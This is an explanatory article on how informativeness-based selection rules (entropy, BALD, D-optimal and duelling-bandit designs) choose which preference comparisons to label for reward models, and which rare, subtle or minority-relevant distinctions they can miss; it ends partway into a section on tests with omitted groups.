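# What informativeness-driven query selection leaves out of preference data

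## Preference comparisons and why only some are labelled

Preference data records choices between alternatives. When used to train language models, it consists mostly of preference comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a judgment by a person or an AI system about which response is better. Developers use these judgments to teach qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact or the right amount of caution. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

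A developer can generate far more comparisons than it can afford to label. Many developers therefore score every comparison in the candidate pool with a formula, called the selection rule, and pay for labels only on the highest-scoring ones. The rule gives the highest scores to comparisons whose labels should improve the model most. Whether the selection leaves out distinctions that people care about depends on the rule and the distinction.

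### From a prompt to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), follows one comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asked whether the system knew who the South African president was. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records only that choice, not the reason for it. The user may have preferred the correct name, the caveat, or simply the fuller sentence, and only many labels together can separate these reasons.

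The labels then train a reward model, which gives each response a score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the output layer with one that produces a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

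P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding ten points to both scores leaves these probabilities the same, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores. The formula also has no term for the person who answers, so it uses one scale for all judges.

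*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test for reward models, includes an example of how small a score difference can be. A reward model scored three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to the correct one, which says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a wrong one that differs only in saying "entanglement" instead of "superposition". On the Bradley-Terry scale, d is 0.01, so the predicted chance that a judge prefers the correct answer is 50.25%. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66, which makes d −0.18 and lowers the correct answer's predicted chance to 45.5%.

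In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, the language model that users will interact with, towards responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons directly but in its usual form keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. Either way, the policy learns about human judgment only through the labelled comparisons, so a distinction that is barely reflected in the labels is unlikely to shape its behaviour.

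### The selection loop

Selection works as a loop. The developer labels a small starting set, fits a reward model to it, scores the candidate pool with the selection rule, sends the top-scoring comparisons to a judge, adds the judge's answers to the data and refits the model. The developer repeats these steps from the scoring onward until the budget or the pool runs out.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) first uses 1,024 labelled prompts to train an ensemble of 20 reward models that differ in their random starting points. The policy then generates 20 responses to each new prompt, and each reward model in effect votes for the response it scores highest. If the votes are spread widely enough, the prompt goes to the expensive judge; otherwise, the ensemble labels it. The cut-off changes with each batch, and the share of prompts sent to the judge ranged from 19% to 66%.

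*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) begins with no labels. Thirty language models answer each prompt, a reward model estimates a score and a margin of uncertainty for every answer, and a selection rule picks two answers for an AI judge to compare. Every prompt yields one comparison, so no topic can drop out of the data, though particular differences between answers can. In *AERO*, whole prompts can go without an outside label.

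The present practice of selecting which comparisons to label goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Each member of an ensemble predicted the winner of many candidate pairs, and people were shown the pairs on which the predictions varied most. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) explains that if a fraction p of the ensemble predicts that the first clip wins, the variance is p(1 − p), which is zero when the members are unanimous and highest when they split evenly. The whole method needed feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, but Christiano and colleagues called their selection rule a crude approximation and reported that it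 made performance worse in some tasks. The survey of related work in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) shows that ensembles are still used to select pairs, alongside rules based on Fisher information, a measure of how much one label should narrow down the model's parameters.

The case for labelling only some comparisons is economic. In the 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. At one dollar, 200,000 labels cost $200,000. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a conventional pipeline trained on 200,000, which at the same price would save some $180,000. However, their labels came from a simulator, a large reward model trained on human feedback. Part of the saving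 also came from updating the policy continuously and changing the training signal, so only some of it is due to the choice of queries. Melikidze and colleagues report results as good as or better than those of fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels. According to the course slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, savings can reach 80%. Other results are less favourable to selection, as the title of *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) suggests.

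The price of a label also depends on the judge. Lambert puts an AI label at less than one cent, so 200,000 would cost less than $2,000. The economic argument for labelling only some comparisons is therefore strongest when people must do the judging, especially experts. Distinctions lost in those cases are also the hardest to recover by other means.

### Three kinds of distinction

A *rare* distinction matters to the judgment but occurs in a small share of the pool. Suppose a user writes that a newsreader is sending them private signals, and asks how to reply. One response offers to help decode the signals. The other takes the fear seriously without confirming the belief, and suggests talking to a doctor. The responses are plainly different and few judges would hesitate between them, but such prompts seldom occur. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025)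 describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on signs of distress in conversations. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report on that work, OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages indicate a problem such as psychosis or mania. A pool of 200,000 messages drawn evenly from such traffic would contain about twenty of them, and a random tenth of the pool about two, so random selection also handles rare distinctions poorly. A rule that found all twenty would be a large improvement, but overall accuracy would barely register the loss if a rule found none.

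A *subtle* distinction changes the model's features or its score only slightly. For example, the correct and incorrect accounts of Schrödinger's cat differ by one word, and their scores differ by 0.01 points. Such errors may be common in a pool, and people who know the physics will agree on the answer. Whether a distinction is subtle depends on the model, since a better one might separate the same two sentences by a wide margin. The problem persists, and *RightDiff* (2026) still uses RM-Bench to test whether reward models miss small differences in content.

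A distinction is *minority-relevant* when a minority of people consistently judge it differently from the majority. Lambert gives two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run before a rest. Lambert uses the pair to illustrate style and does not say who prefers which, but suppose that 70% of people choose the warm reply and 30% reliably choose the blunt one. Requests like this are common, and the replies are worded very differently, so the distinction is neither rare nor subtle. Selection might lose the fact that a stable group of people prefers the blunt reply.

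The categories can also overlap. OpenAI describes signs of self-harm risk as subtle, sometimes spread across several messages or buried in an otherwise ordinary conversation, and calls the moments that matter rare. But because the three properties can occur separately, evidence about one does not apply to the others. For example, a rule that is good at finding unusual prompts may miss one-word errors, and a reward model that catches those errors may still average out a minority's preferences.

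### Model uncertainty and label disagreement

Selection rules favour pairs with uncertain predictions, and a prediction near 50% can arise in two ways. Half of an ensemble might give the first response a 95% chance of winning while the other half gives it 5%, which averages to 50%. This is model uncertainty, and more labels remove it by showing which half is right. Alternatively, every member might predict 50% because people divide evenly on the pair. This is label disagreement, which remains however many labels the developer collects.

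Singhal and colleagues set out a standard formula that separates the two. It uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For a choice between two responses, entropy runs from 0 (certain) to 0.693 (even odds). Model uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' separate predictions. This is 0.693 − 0.199, or about 0.49, for the divided ensemble and 0.693 − 0.693, or zero, for the ensemble that unanimously predicts 50%. Plain uncertainty sampling, which labels the comparisons whose outcome the current model is least sure of, uses only the average prediction, so it ranks the two pairs equally. The Stanford slides describe the better target as a query that the model is uncertain about but a person can answer clearly.

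*AERO* acts on the second term of the formula. It excludes any pair for which the members' average entropy exceeds 0.6, on the ground that such pairs are intrinsically ambiguous. When the members agree, this excludes predictions between 29% and 71%. The filter saves money on pairs that really are ambiguous, but it can also drop others. An ensemble that had perfectly learned the 70/30 division over the blunt and warm replies would predict 70%, with an entropy of 0.611, and the filter would drop the pair. It would also drop the one-word error about Schrödinger's cat if every member scored the two sentences as the model in RM-Bench did, although no physicist would call that pair ambiguous. The entropy term cannot distinguish predictions that are near 50% because people disagree from those that are near 50% because the members have failed to learn a difference.

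The filter's record during training also supports this. It dropped the most pairs just after the starting set, when the ensemble had seen few labels, and by about the thirtieth round it was dropping only five to ten per round. Singhal and colleagues attribute the decline partly to ensemble members getting better at telling responses apart, which means that some early pairs seemed ambiguous only because the ensemble had not yet learned to distinguish them. The filter reduced the total number of training comparisons by only about 5.5%, and nobody measured which comparisons were lost.

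Even a perfect estimate of how often labels disagree would not show why they disagree. If the dataset does not record who answered, a 30% minority with settled views produces the same labels as a crowd that answers carelessly 60% of the time, because half of the careless answers are right by chance and the other half leave 30% of the labels wrong. Lambert lists whether to treat annotator disagreement as noise or as signal among the field's open questions. In the statistical survey, Liu and colleagues treat it as signal in PRISM, where differences between users are part of what one can learn from the data.

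### Two meanings of coverage

Survey statisticians speak of coverage error when an estimate is wrong because some units of the population had no chance of entering the sample. Drawing a larger sample in the same way does not fix it. In reinforcement learning theory, coverage instead means the overlap between the responses in the data and the responses that the policy produces. Theorists often state it as a limit on the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability in the data. If the policy often writes text that the data almost never contains, this ratio becomes very large and the reward model has to extrapolate. Asghari and colleagues use coverage in this second sense when they note that methods with a fixed source of responses have trouble with data coverage.

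Either can fail without the other. If a developer removes all messages from distressed users before selection starts, the pool has a gap in the survey sense, even if its responses closely resemble the policy's. A pool may also hold every sort of prompt and give each an equal chance, while the policy drifts towards long, heavily formatted answers that no judge has compared. Sampling new responses from the current policy fixes the second problem but not the first. The survey sense is the relevant one for distinctions lost through selection, because a rule that always takes the top scorers gives every comparison below the cut-off an inclusion probability (chance of being selected) of zero in that round.

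An experiment can show which distinctions get fewer labels under a selection rule than under random selection, and whether the trained reward model judges them worse. It would draw two sets of comparisons from the same candidate pool with the same budget, one selected by the rule and one at random, and train the same reward model on each. For each distinction, it would count the relevant labels in both sets and measure how accurately each model judges new comparisons that depend on that distinction. If the distinction is relevant to a minority, the accuracy measure has to include the minority's own answers, because accuracy against the majority label would hide the loss. Both the count and the accuracy are needed because a model may learn a distinction from few labels if it can learn the same thing from related comparisons.

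## How selection rules score a comparison

Selection rules differ in which information they use from the current reward model. Some use only the predicted chance that one response wins. Others compare the predictions of several models, or use the features a model computes its scores from. This input determines which comparisons score near zero, and under a fixed budget those comparisons get no label.

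### Entropy and margin

Uncertainty sampling usually scores a pair by the entropy of its predicted outcome. If p is the predicted chance that the first response wins, the score is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The score falls from its maximum at p = 50% to 0.056 at 99% and 0.008 at 99.9%. Margin sampling instead chooses the pairs with the smallest gaps in reward between the two responses, whichever response is ahead. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap determines p, so the two rules choose the same pairs.

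Both rules use only that one prediction to score a pair of responses. A pair of poems and a pair of tax calculations get the same score if the model predicts 60% for both, and a pair with a 99.9% prediction scores near zero even if the prediction is wrong. A batch's score is the sum of its pairs' scores, so a hundred near-copies of one evenly matched pair score as highly as a hundred different evenly matched pairs. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) illustrates the resulting pattern with a toy problem in which each response is a point on a plane and the true reward has two peaks. The entropy rule mostly paired points with similar rewards, much as random selection did.

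Both rules treat label disagreement like model uncertainty, so they can keep selecting questions with noisy answers, as Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues explain in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011).

### Disagreement between models

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes ensemble disagreement as the most common uncertainty-based rule for neural reward models. Christiano and colleagues measured it as the variance of the models' votes. Since each model only votes for a winner, the score ignores how strongly it favours that winner. If ten models give the first response a 51% chance of winning and ten give it 49%, the votes split evenly and the pair gets the maximum score of 0.25. A pair on which ten models predict 95% and ten predict 5% gets the same score.

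Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) does distinguish these two pairs, scoring the 95/5 pair 0.49 and the 51/49 pair only 0.0002. Its formula is the one for model uncertainty in the previous section, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Houlsby and colleagues derived it from the goal of choosing the label that most reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing that reduction directly would mean updating the model for each possible answer to each candidate question, or 40,000 updates for a pool of 20,000 pairs. They avoided these updates by calculating how much information the parameters carry about the answer, which equals the information the answer carries about the parameters and requires only predictions.

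BALD is zero whenever all the models predict the same probability, whether that is 50% or 99%. It therefore stops selecting an evenly split pair once the models have learned the split, but it also skips any pair on which they all make the same mistake. To extend the rule to preferences, Houlsby and colleagues treated a pair of responses, u and v, as a single item whose value is the difference between theirs. In their model, the variance of that difference is k(u,u) + k(v,v) − 2k(u,v), where the function k measures how closely the values of two responses vary together. If k does not distinguish u from v, the variance and the score are both zero.

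Developers cannot compute the full distribution over a large network's parameters, so they approximate it with a sample of models. The sample can come from an ensemble or from dropout, which switches off random parts of one network. Zhou and Biyik instead train a network on a small starting set, extract the main directions in which its parameters moved, and track uncertainty only along those directions. This is much faster than training an ensemble. But the sampled models are identical in every other direction, so they cannot disagree about a difference that only changes in those other directions would capture.

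Selecting comparisons in batches causes a further problem. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that BALD was meant for choosing one item and retraining immediately, whereas in practice developers usually take a whole batch of top scorers. Two copies of the 95/5 pair have a combined score of 0.99, but their labels can only help show which half of the ensemble is right, which provides at most 0.693. The sum counts some information twice, and labels used on the copies are not available for other distinctions.

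### Fisher information: when a close pair is not informative

The rules above work with predictions. Fisher information also takes account of how the two responses differ. The last layer of a typical reward model multiplies each of a response's features by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the list of differences between the two responses' features and θ is the list of weights, the score gap is d = xᵀθ, and one label contributes the information

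p(1 − p) x xᵀ

The Fisher information of a comparison is a matrix with a row and a column for each feature. The inverse of the total over all labels approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights. A comparison adds much to this total only if its outcome is uncertain and the two responses have different features. Shen and colleagues illustrate the first condition with chess, where a game between the world champion and a beginner provides little information about the strength of either.

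The two requirements can conflict. Take a model with one feature whose weight is 1, so that the score gap equals the feature difference, and suppose the developer can choose pairs with any gap. The information from one label is then d²p(1 − p):

| Score gap d | Predicted chance of winning | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 0.250 | 0.000025 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
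| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.166 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.0045 |

Information peaks where d × tanh(d/2) = 2, at a gap of about 2.4 points. The outcome is 92% predictable at that gap, yet one label carries more than twice as much information as at a gap of 1. Doubling a small feature difference quadruples d² while barely reducing p(1 − p), so information grows with the gap until the outcome becomes too predictable.

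The result changes if every x has the same length and the pairs differ only in direction, which is possible with two or more features. The total information, summed over the features, is then proportional to p(1 − p) alone and peaks at 50/50. "Informative" therefore means "close to 50/50" only when the overall size of the feature difference is fixed. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that comparing two excellent responses that lie near each other in feature space yields little information, while comparing one of them with a more distant response yields more.

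Selection rules can score the same pair very differently. The correct and incorrect accounts of Schrödinger's cat have a gap of 0.01 points, which gives the pair almost the highest possible entropy score, but in the one-feature model the pair carries about 17,600 times less Fisher information than the best pair. With many features, its Fisher information depends on whether the gap is small because the features barely differ or because large differences cancel out.

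### D-optimal design and the rare feature

To choose a set of queries, a rule has to reduce the total information matrix to a single number. A-optimal designs minimise the average variance of the estimated weights, and G-optimal designs minimise the largest variance of any prediction. D-optimal designs maximise the determinant of the matrix, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. Shen and colleagues prefer the determinant because it doesn't require inverting the matrix or specifying which cases the model will have to predict.

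A theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz published in 1960 connects the determinant to the worst-predicted case. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extended it to lists of responses, of which a pair is the simplest case. Let πᵢ be the share of queries that go to pair i, let xᵢ be its feature difference, and let V be the sum of πᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ over the pool. This linear version leaves out p(1 − p). If the pairs in the pool vary in k independent features, the following conditions are equivalent:

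- The shares maximise the determinant of V.
- The shares minimise the largest value of xᵢᵀV⁻¹xᵢ in the pool.
- That largest value equals k.

The quantity xᵢᵀV⁻¹xᵢ is proportional to the variance of the predicted score gap for pair i. It also measures how fast the logarithm of the determinant grows when pair i gets more weight. Its average over the queries is always k, so its largest value cannot be lower than k. If it exceeded k for some pair, moving queries to that pair would increase the determinant, so no pair exceeds k when the determinant is at its maximum. A D-optimal design therefore limits the prediction error for every pair in the pool, including one with a feature that no other pair has.

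Suppose that in a pool of 1,000 pairs, the responses differ only in feature A in 990 pairs and only in feature B in the other 10, always by one unit. If A gets a share a of the queries and B gets a share b, the determinant is a × b, which is highest when both are one half. D-optimal design therefore gives B half of all queries, while random selection gives it 1% on average. With a budget of 100 queries and repeats allowed, the 10 B pairs receive 50 queries in total. The largest value of xᵢᵀV⁻¹xᵢ is then 2, the value the theorem gives for two features. Under random selection, it would be 100 for the B pairs.

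The calculation does not depend on how common B is, so B would still get half of the queries if the pool held only one B pair. Making B's feature difference smaller does not change the split either, unless the design includes a prior, which reduces the share of queries given to small features. The split also stays the same if the model can easily predict every B pair, because a constant factor p(1 − p) only rescales the determinant. If pairs could not be repeated, the rule would select all ten B pairs and use the other ninety queries on A. Mukherjee and colleagues give a similar example, in which only one of L lists contains a certain feature. Uniformly sampling n lists yields about n/L observations of that feature, so the guarantee on the worst prediction weakens as the pool grows.

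The theorem also implies that an optimal design can cover the pool poorly, because some optimal design always queries at most k(k + 1)/2 distinct pairs, however large the pool. In the example, querying one A pair and one B pair fifty times each gives the same determinant as any other even split. The remaining 998 pairs can then have an inclusion probability of zero without lowering the determinant, which is harmless only if A and B are the only differences that matter.

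### Applying D-optimal design to reward models

The full Bradley-Terry information includes p(1 − p), which depends on the weights the labels are meant to reveal. *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model* shows that the structure of the best design changes substantially with those weights, and proposes compromise designs that perform well whatever the weights are. *Optimal Designs for Second-Order Interactions in Paired Comparison Experiments with Binary Attributes* (2018) notes that the simpler linear design corresponds to the Bradley-Terry model when every choice is assumed to be 50/50.

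Several methods for language models and robots nevertheless use the linear version. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate the shares before collecting any labels, then draw queries in those proportions. Scheid and colleagues do much the same with features from a text encoder or from a trained model with its last layer removed. They use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which approximates the best shares by solving a series of simpler problems. A developer can send out all the queries at once, but the answers can't change which pairs are chosen.

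Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build the set one query at a time. At each step, their algorithm adds the pair that most increases the determinant, even if it has chosen that pair before. It stops once the determinant matches the value it would have if every pair in the batch were labeled once. In the 1,000-pair example, starting from twice the identity matrix, it would alternate between A and B and stop after 215 queries. That is 785 fewer labels, and the reduction comes entirely from A, since B would get 107 queries instead of 10.

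Shen and colleagues keep the factor p(1 − p) and use the current model's predictions for p. They take the features from the last hidden layer of the reward model and retrain the whole model after each batch of labels. Treating only the last layer of a deep network as uncertain is an approximation, and Liu and colleagues point out that nobody has fully studied how good such approximations are.

Shen and colleagues cannot check every possible subset, so they score each pair by how much the determinant for the whole pool depends on it. If p(1 − p) is the same throughout the example pool, each B pair scores 99 times as much as each A pair. With a budget of ten, taking the highest-scoring pairs would select the ten B pairs and no A pairs, so the determinant for the selected set would be zero. As an alternative, they mention drawing pairs with probabilities proportional to their scores, which would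 give B about half of the draws. The shortcut can thus over-sample a rare feature far more than the criterion it approximates would.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, change the design's objective to minimising ½ tr(G I⁻¹), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. I is the information about human preferences that remains after allowing for the AI judge's biases, and G measures how much an error in each weight would change the policy's responses. If a judge favours long answers and a quality feature always rises with length, the judge's labels cannot separate the two, so they add nothing to I for that feature. Learning its weight then requires trusted human labels or pairs in which the feature does not rise with length.

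The matrix G is an average over the prompts used for evaluation, so frequency matters again. Suppose those prompts have the same mix as the example pool, the judge is unbiased, and the features are otherwise alike. A then has a weight of 0.99 in G and B a weight of 0.01. The best share of queries for each feature is proportional to the square root of its weight, which gives B about 9%. That is nine times its share under random selection, but far less than the half it gets under D-optimal design. Du and colleagues select distinct comparisons, and the ten available B pairs would be enough to fill B's share of a 100-query budget. A feature that never affects the policy's responses to the evaluation prompts has no weight in G, so the design does not prioritize labels for it.

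### Settling the winner of every pair

D-optimal and G-optimal designs reduce uncertainty about scores, even when that uncertainty no longer affects which response the model ranks first. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels if the goal is to predict the winner of every pair. Suppose the plausible score gaps run from 1 to 5 for one pair and from −0.2 to 0.4 for another. The first range is much wider but lies entirely above zero, so the winner is settled. The second includes zero, so either response might be better.

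Their design minimises, for the worst pair in the pool,

(standard error of the predicted gap) / |true gap|

G-optimal design has no such denominator. Because the true gaps are unknown, the algorithm works in rounds: it estimates the gaps, removes pairs with a clear winner, and designs the next queries for the rest. At the end it resends all the chosen queries and fits the final model to the new answers, because its error guarantee does not hold for queries chosen in response to earlier answers. A simpler greedy version scores each pair by the half-width of its range minus the absolute value of the estimated gap. The two pairs above score −1 and 0.2, so the greedy rule chooses the one scoring 0.2, which has the narrower range.

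The guarantee depends on the particular problem, not only on the worst case. Zhao and Jun compare their greedy rule with a G-optimal method on a problem with k separate features, where every gap is 1 except one small gap, ε. The G-optimal method needs on the order of k/ε² labels, and the greedy rule needs on the order of k + 1/ε². With 100 features and an ε of 0.1, these are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. The greedy rule needs fewer because it concentrates labels on the one close comparison.

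How many queries a rare distinction gets depends on how close the comparison is. Suppose A pairs in the 1,000-pair pool have a score gap of 2 and B pairs have a gap of 0.2. With the true gaps known, the instance-dependent design gives B about 98% of the queries. If the gaps are swapped, B gets about 2%. The shares are inversely proportional to d²p(1 − p), the quantity in the one-feature table, so a gap near 2.4 gets the fewest queries. The theory assumes that every pair has a true winner. If people split exactly evenly on a pair, its true gap is zero and no number of labels can identify a winner, so the pair could use up much of the budget.

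### Duelling-bandit rules and large quality gaps

Another group of rules chooses two responses from several candidates for the same prompt. The task is known as a duelling bandit: the learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. Melikidze and colleagues use an ensemble to give each response a lower and an upper bound, which are its average score minus and plus a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation. Suppose four responses have these ranges:

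- Response 1: 2.5 to 3.5
- Response 2: 1.8 to 2.8
- Response 3: −1 to 3
- Response 4: −1.5 to −0.5

The rules they compare would then choose as follows:

| Rule | How it chooses | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | widest range for the chance of winning | 2 and 3 |
| Double Thompson sampling (DTS) | draws a random score from each range and takes the highest, then redraws until another response is highest | almost always 1 with 2 or 3 |
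| MaxMinLCB | response with the best worst-case chance against any rival, then the rival most likely to beat it | 1 and 3 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | highest score in one random draw, lowest in another | 1 and 4, about nine times in ten |
| DeltaUCB | largest chance of winning if the bounds are as favourable as possible | 1 and 4 |

InfoMax only explores. For responses 2 and 3, the chance that response 2 wins could be anywhere from 23% to 98%, a range of 75 points. For responses 1 and 4, the range is only 4 points. Double Thompson sampling also explores, but only among responses that might be the best. It can never choose response 4, because that response's upper bound is below response 1's lower bound. It would therefore collect few labels that distinguish between two kinds of poor answer.

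DRTS and DeltaUCB favour pairs with large differences in quality. Melikidze and colleagues based them on the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the difference in quality between two training responses matters more than how good either one is. Shen and colleagues test a simpler rule of the same kind, which takes the pairs with the largest predicted score gap. These rules favour nearly the opposite kind of pair to entropy sampling. If the scores are well known, two responses that differ by one crucial word are the last pair they would choose.

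Another problem is that InfoMax and DeltaUCB combine the bounds as if the two scores could vary independently. The ensemble members may disagree about how good two near-identical responses are but agree that they are equally good. If both scores range from −1 to 1, InfoMax calculates that the first response's chance of winning lies between 12% and 88%. Yet every member predicts 50%, so BALD would be zero. InfoMax can therefore use a label on a comparison about which the ensemble members already agree.

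### Differences that the features do not express

In the 1,000-pair example, B received half of the queries because the model had a feature for it. If the model's representation does not encode B, the two responses in each B pair have the same features, so the feature difference x and the matrix p(1 − p)xxᵀ are both zero. Adding a B pair then leaves the determinant unchanged, and D-optimal design selects only A pairs, even though the responses and people's opinions of them are the same as before. An ensemble with the same features does not help, because every member gives the two responses equal scores and BALD is again zero.

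Entropy sampling would do the reverse. With equal scores, the prediction for every B pair is 50%, so all ten would get the maximum score. But so would a plain tie, or a pair with any other difference that the model fails to register. The labels would not help the last layer either, because the adjustment from each label is proportional to x, which is zero. A selection rule can favor a particular difference only if its features express it, so when entropy sampling or InfoMax selects a pair whose difference the model cannot represent, the selection does not depend on what that difference is.

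The source of the features therefore matters as much as the formula. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on informative embeddings, the numerical representations of text that the reward model takes as input. They retrain the layers above the embeddings after each batch, so a difference that scored zero in one round may score higher later if the embeddings contain it and other labels teach the model to use it. Melikidze and colleagues train only small networks on top of a frozen language model during selection.

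The model that selects the data may also differ from the one that learns from it. Melikidze and colleagues train separate models on the finished datasets. In such a pipeline, the final reward model might be able to learn B but receive no suitable labels, because the selecting model had no feature for B. Random selection does not depend on features, so with a budget of 100 it would label one of the ten B pairs on average, while a D-optimal rule without a feature for B would label none.

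## Rare distinctions that the model is confidently wrong about

A rare distinction can go unlabelled even when the model's features express it. A confident prediction gets a low entropy score whether or not it is right, so uncertainty sampling will skip a pair the model confidently gets wrong as long as less certain pairs remain. The error then persists because no label contradicts it.

Researchers call this the missed-cluster effect. In *DEUCE*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) define it as the neglect of certain classes, or of clusters within classes, by an active learning strategy, in which a model chooses which examples people label. They credit Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006) with first recognising it in text classification. Schütze and colleagues gave evidence that no general and efficient method removes the bias, though they described situations in which active learning succeeds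 despite it.

### Four groups on a line

Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, demonstrates the effect with points on a line, each of which is either + or −. The only classifiers allowed are cut-offs, which label everything to their left − and everything to their right +. The points lie in four groups, and these labels reproduce Dasgupta's error rates:

| Group, left to right | Share of data | True labels | Cut-off in the middle of group 3 | Cut-off between groups 1 and 2 |
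|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | all − | correct | correct |
| 2 | 5% | all + | all wrong | correct |
| 3 | 5% | left half −, right half + | correct | left half wrong |
| 4 | 45% | all + | correct | correct |
| Total error | | | 5% | 2.5% |

The learner first labels a few random points. If it labels ten, there is a 35% chance that all ten come from the two outer groups. In that case, it puts its cut-off between the − and + points it has seen, which lands in group 3, at the centre of the line. From then on it queries whichever point is nearest the cut-off. A − moves the cut-off right and a + moves it left, so each answer narrows the gap inside group 3, and the next query comes from there too. The cut-off settles in the middle of group 3 with an error of 5%. The learner never queries group 2 and labels all of it −.

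Unlimited labels would not fix this, because the learner's final cut-off already agrees with every label it has collected. In a finite pool, it would eventually use up group 3 and have to query other groups, but in a pool of 200,000, group 3 holds 10,000 points. Langford uses the same example in the lecture slides *Active Learning* and adds that the problem occurs in practice.

A larger starting set helps only if the overlooked groups are not too rare. With groups 2 and 3 each holding 5% of the data, the chance that 50 random points miss both falls to 0.5%. If each held 0.1%, the chance would be 90%.

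### Keeping every plausible classifier

The learner goes wrong because it bases its confidence on a single cut-off. When it has labels only from the outer groups, every cut-off between those groups fits the labels perfectly, but some of these cut-offs label group 2 as + and others label it −. A method by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, which Dasgupta describes, keeps all the classifiers that fit the labels so far and queries any point on which two of them disagree, so it would query group 2.

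In this strict form, the method works only if some classifier makes no mistakes. None does here, so once the learner has a + from group 2 and a − from group 3, no cut-off fits both. A later method by Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni keeps every classifier whose error so far is within some margin of the lowest, and the margin shrinks as data accumulate. The cut-off in group 3 has an error 2.5 points above the best, so the method drops it once the margin falls below 2.5 points.

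When all the remaining classifiers agree on a point's label, this method adds the point to the training data with that label. The training data therefore keep the same mix of points as the pool. Some of these labels will be wrong, but each wrong one adds the same error to every remaining classifier, so their ranking does not change.

*AERO*, the method by Singhal and colleagues described earlier, also fills in labels when its models agree, but it uses only 20 trained reward models. If all 20 make the same mistake on a rare comparison, the mistake enters the training data as a label. An ensemble is a small sample of the models that would fit the data. If 5% of those models would pick the other response on a rare comparison, 20 models drawn independently would still be unanimous 36% of the time. Models trained on the same labels from the same pretrained network are probably more alike than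 independent draws.

Dasgupta notes that the margins theory provides are usually far too wide, so the method queries too many points when it keeps the full guarantee. In a ten-dimensional test with an ideal margin, which nobody could calculate in practice, the method queried fewer than 70 of 500 points. After 50 queries it reached an accuracy that ordinary training needed about 500 labels to match. However, it had no advantage until the error had fallen to about 8%, and the lowest possible error was 5%.

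Hanneke proves in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that a suitable active learner can improve on random selection for every class of classifiers, even when none of the classifiers is perfect. The main term in the number of labels it needs is the term for random selection multiplied by a factor proportional to the best achievable error. With a best error of 2.5%, as in the four-group example, that factor is about one-fortieth, ignoring constants. The missed cluster therefore results from querying nearest the boundary of one fitted model, not from selecting queries in general.

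### A test with omitted groups

Pretrained language models might avoid the problem if their representations already separate the overlooked group from the rest. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) tested this on two text classification tasks where about 1% of documents belonged to the target class. At that prevalence, people usually find their first examples by keyword search, which introduces its own bias. For instance, news articles containing the phrase "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives on contraception.

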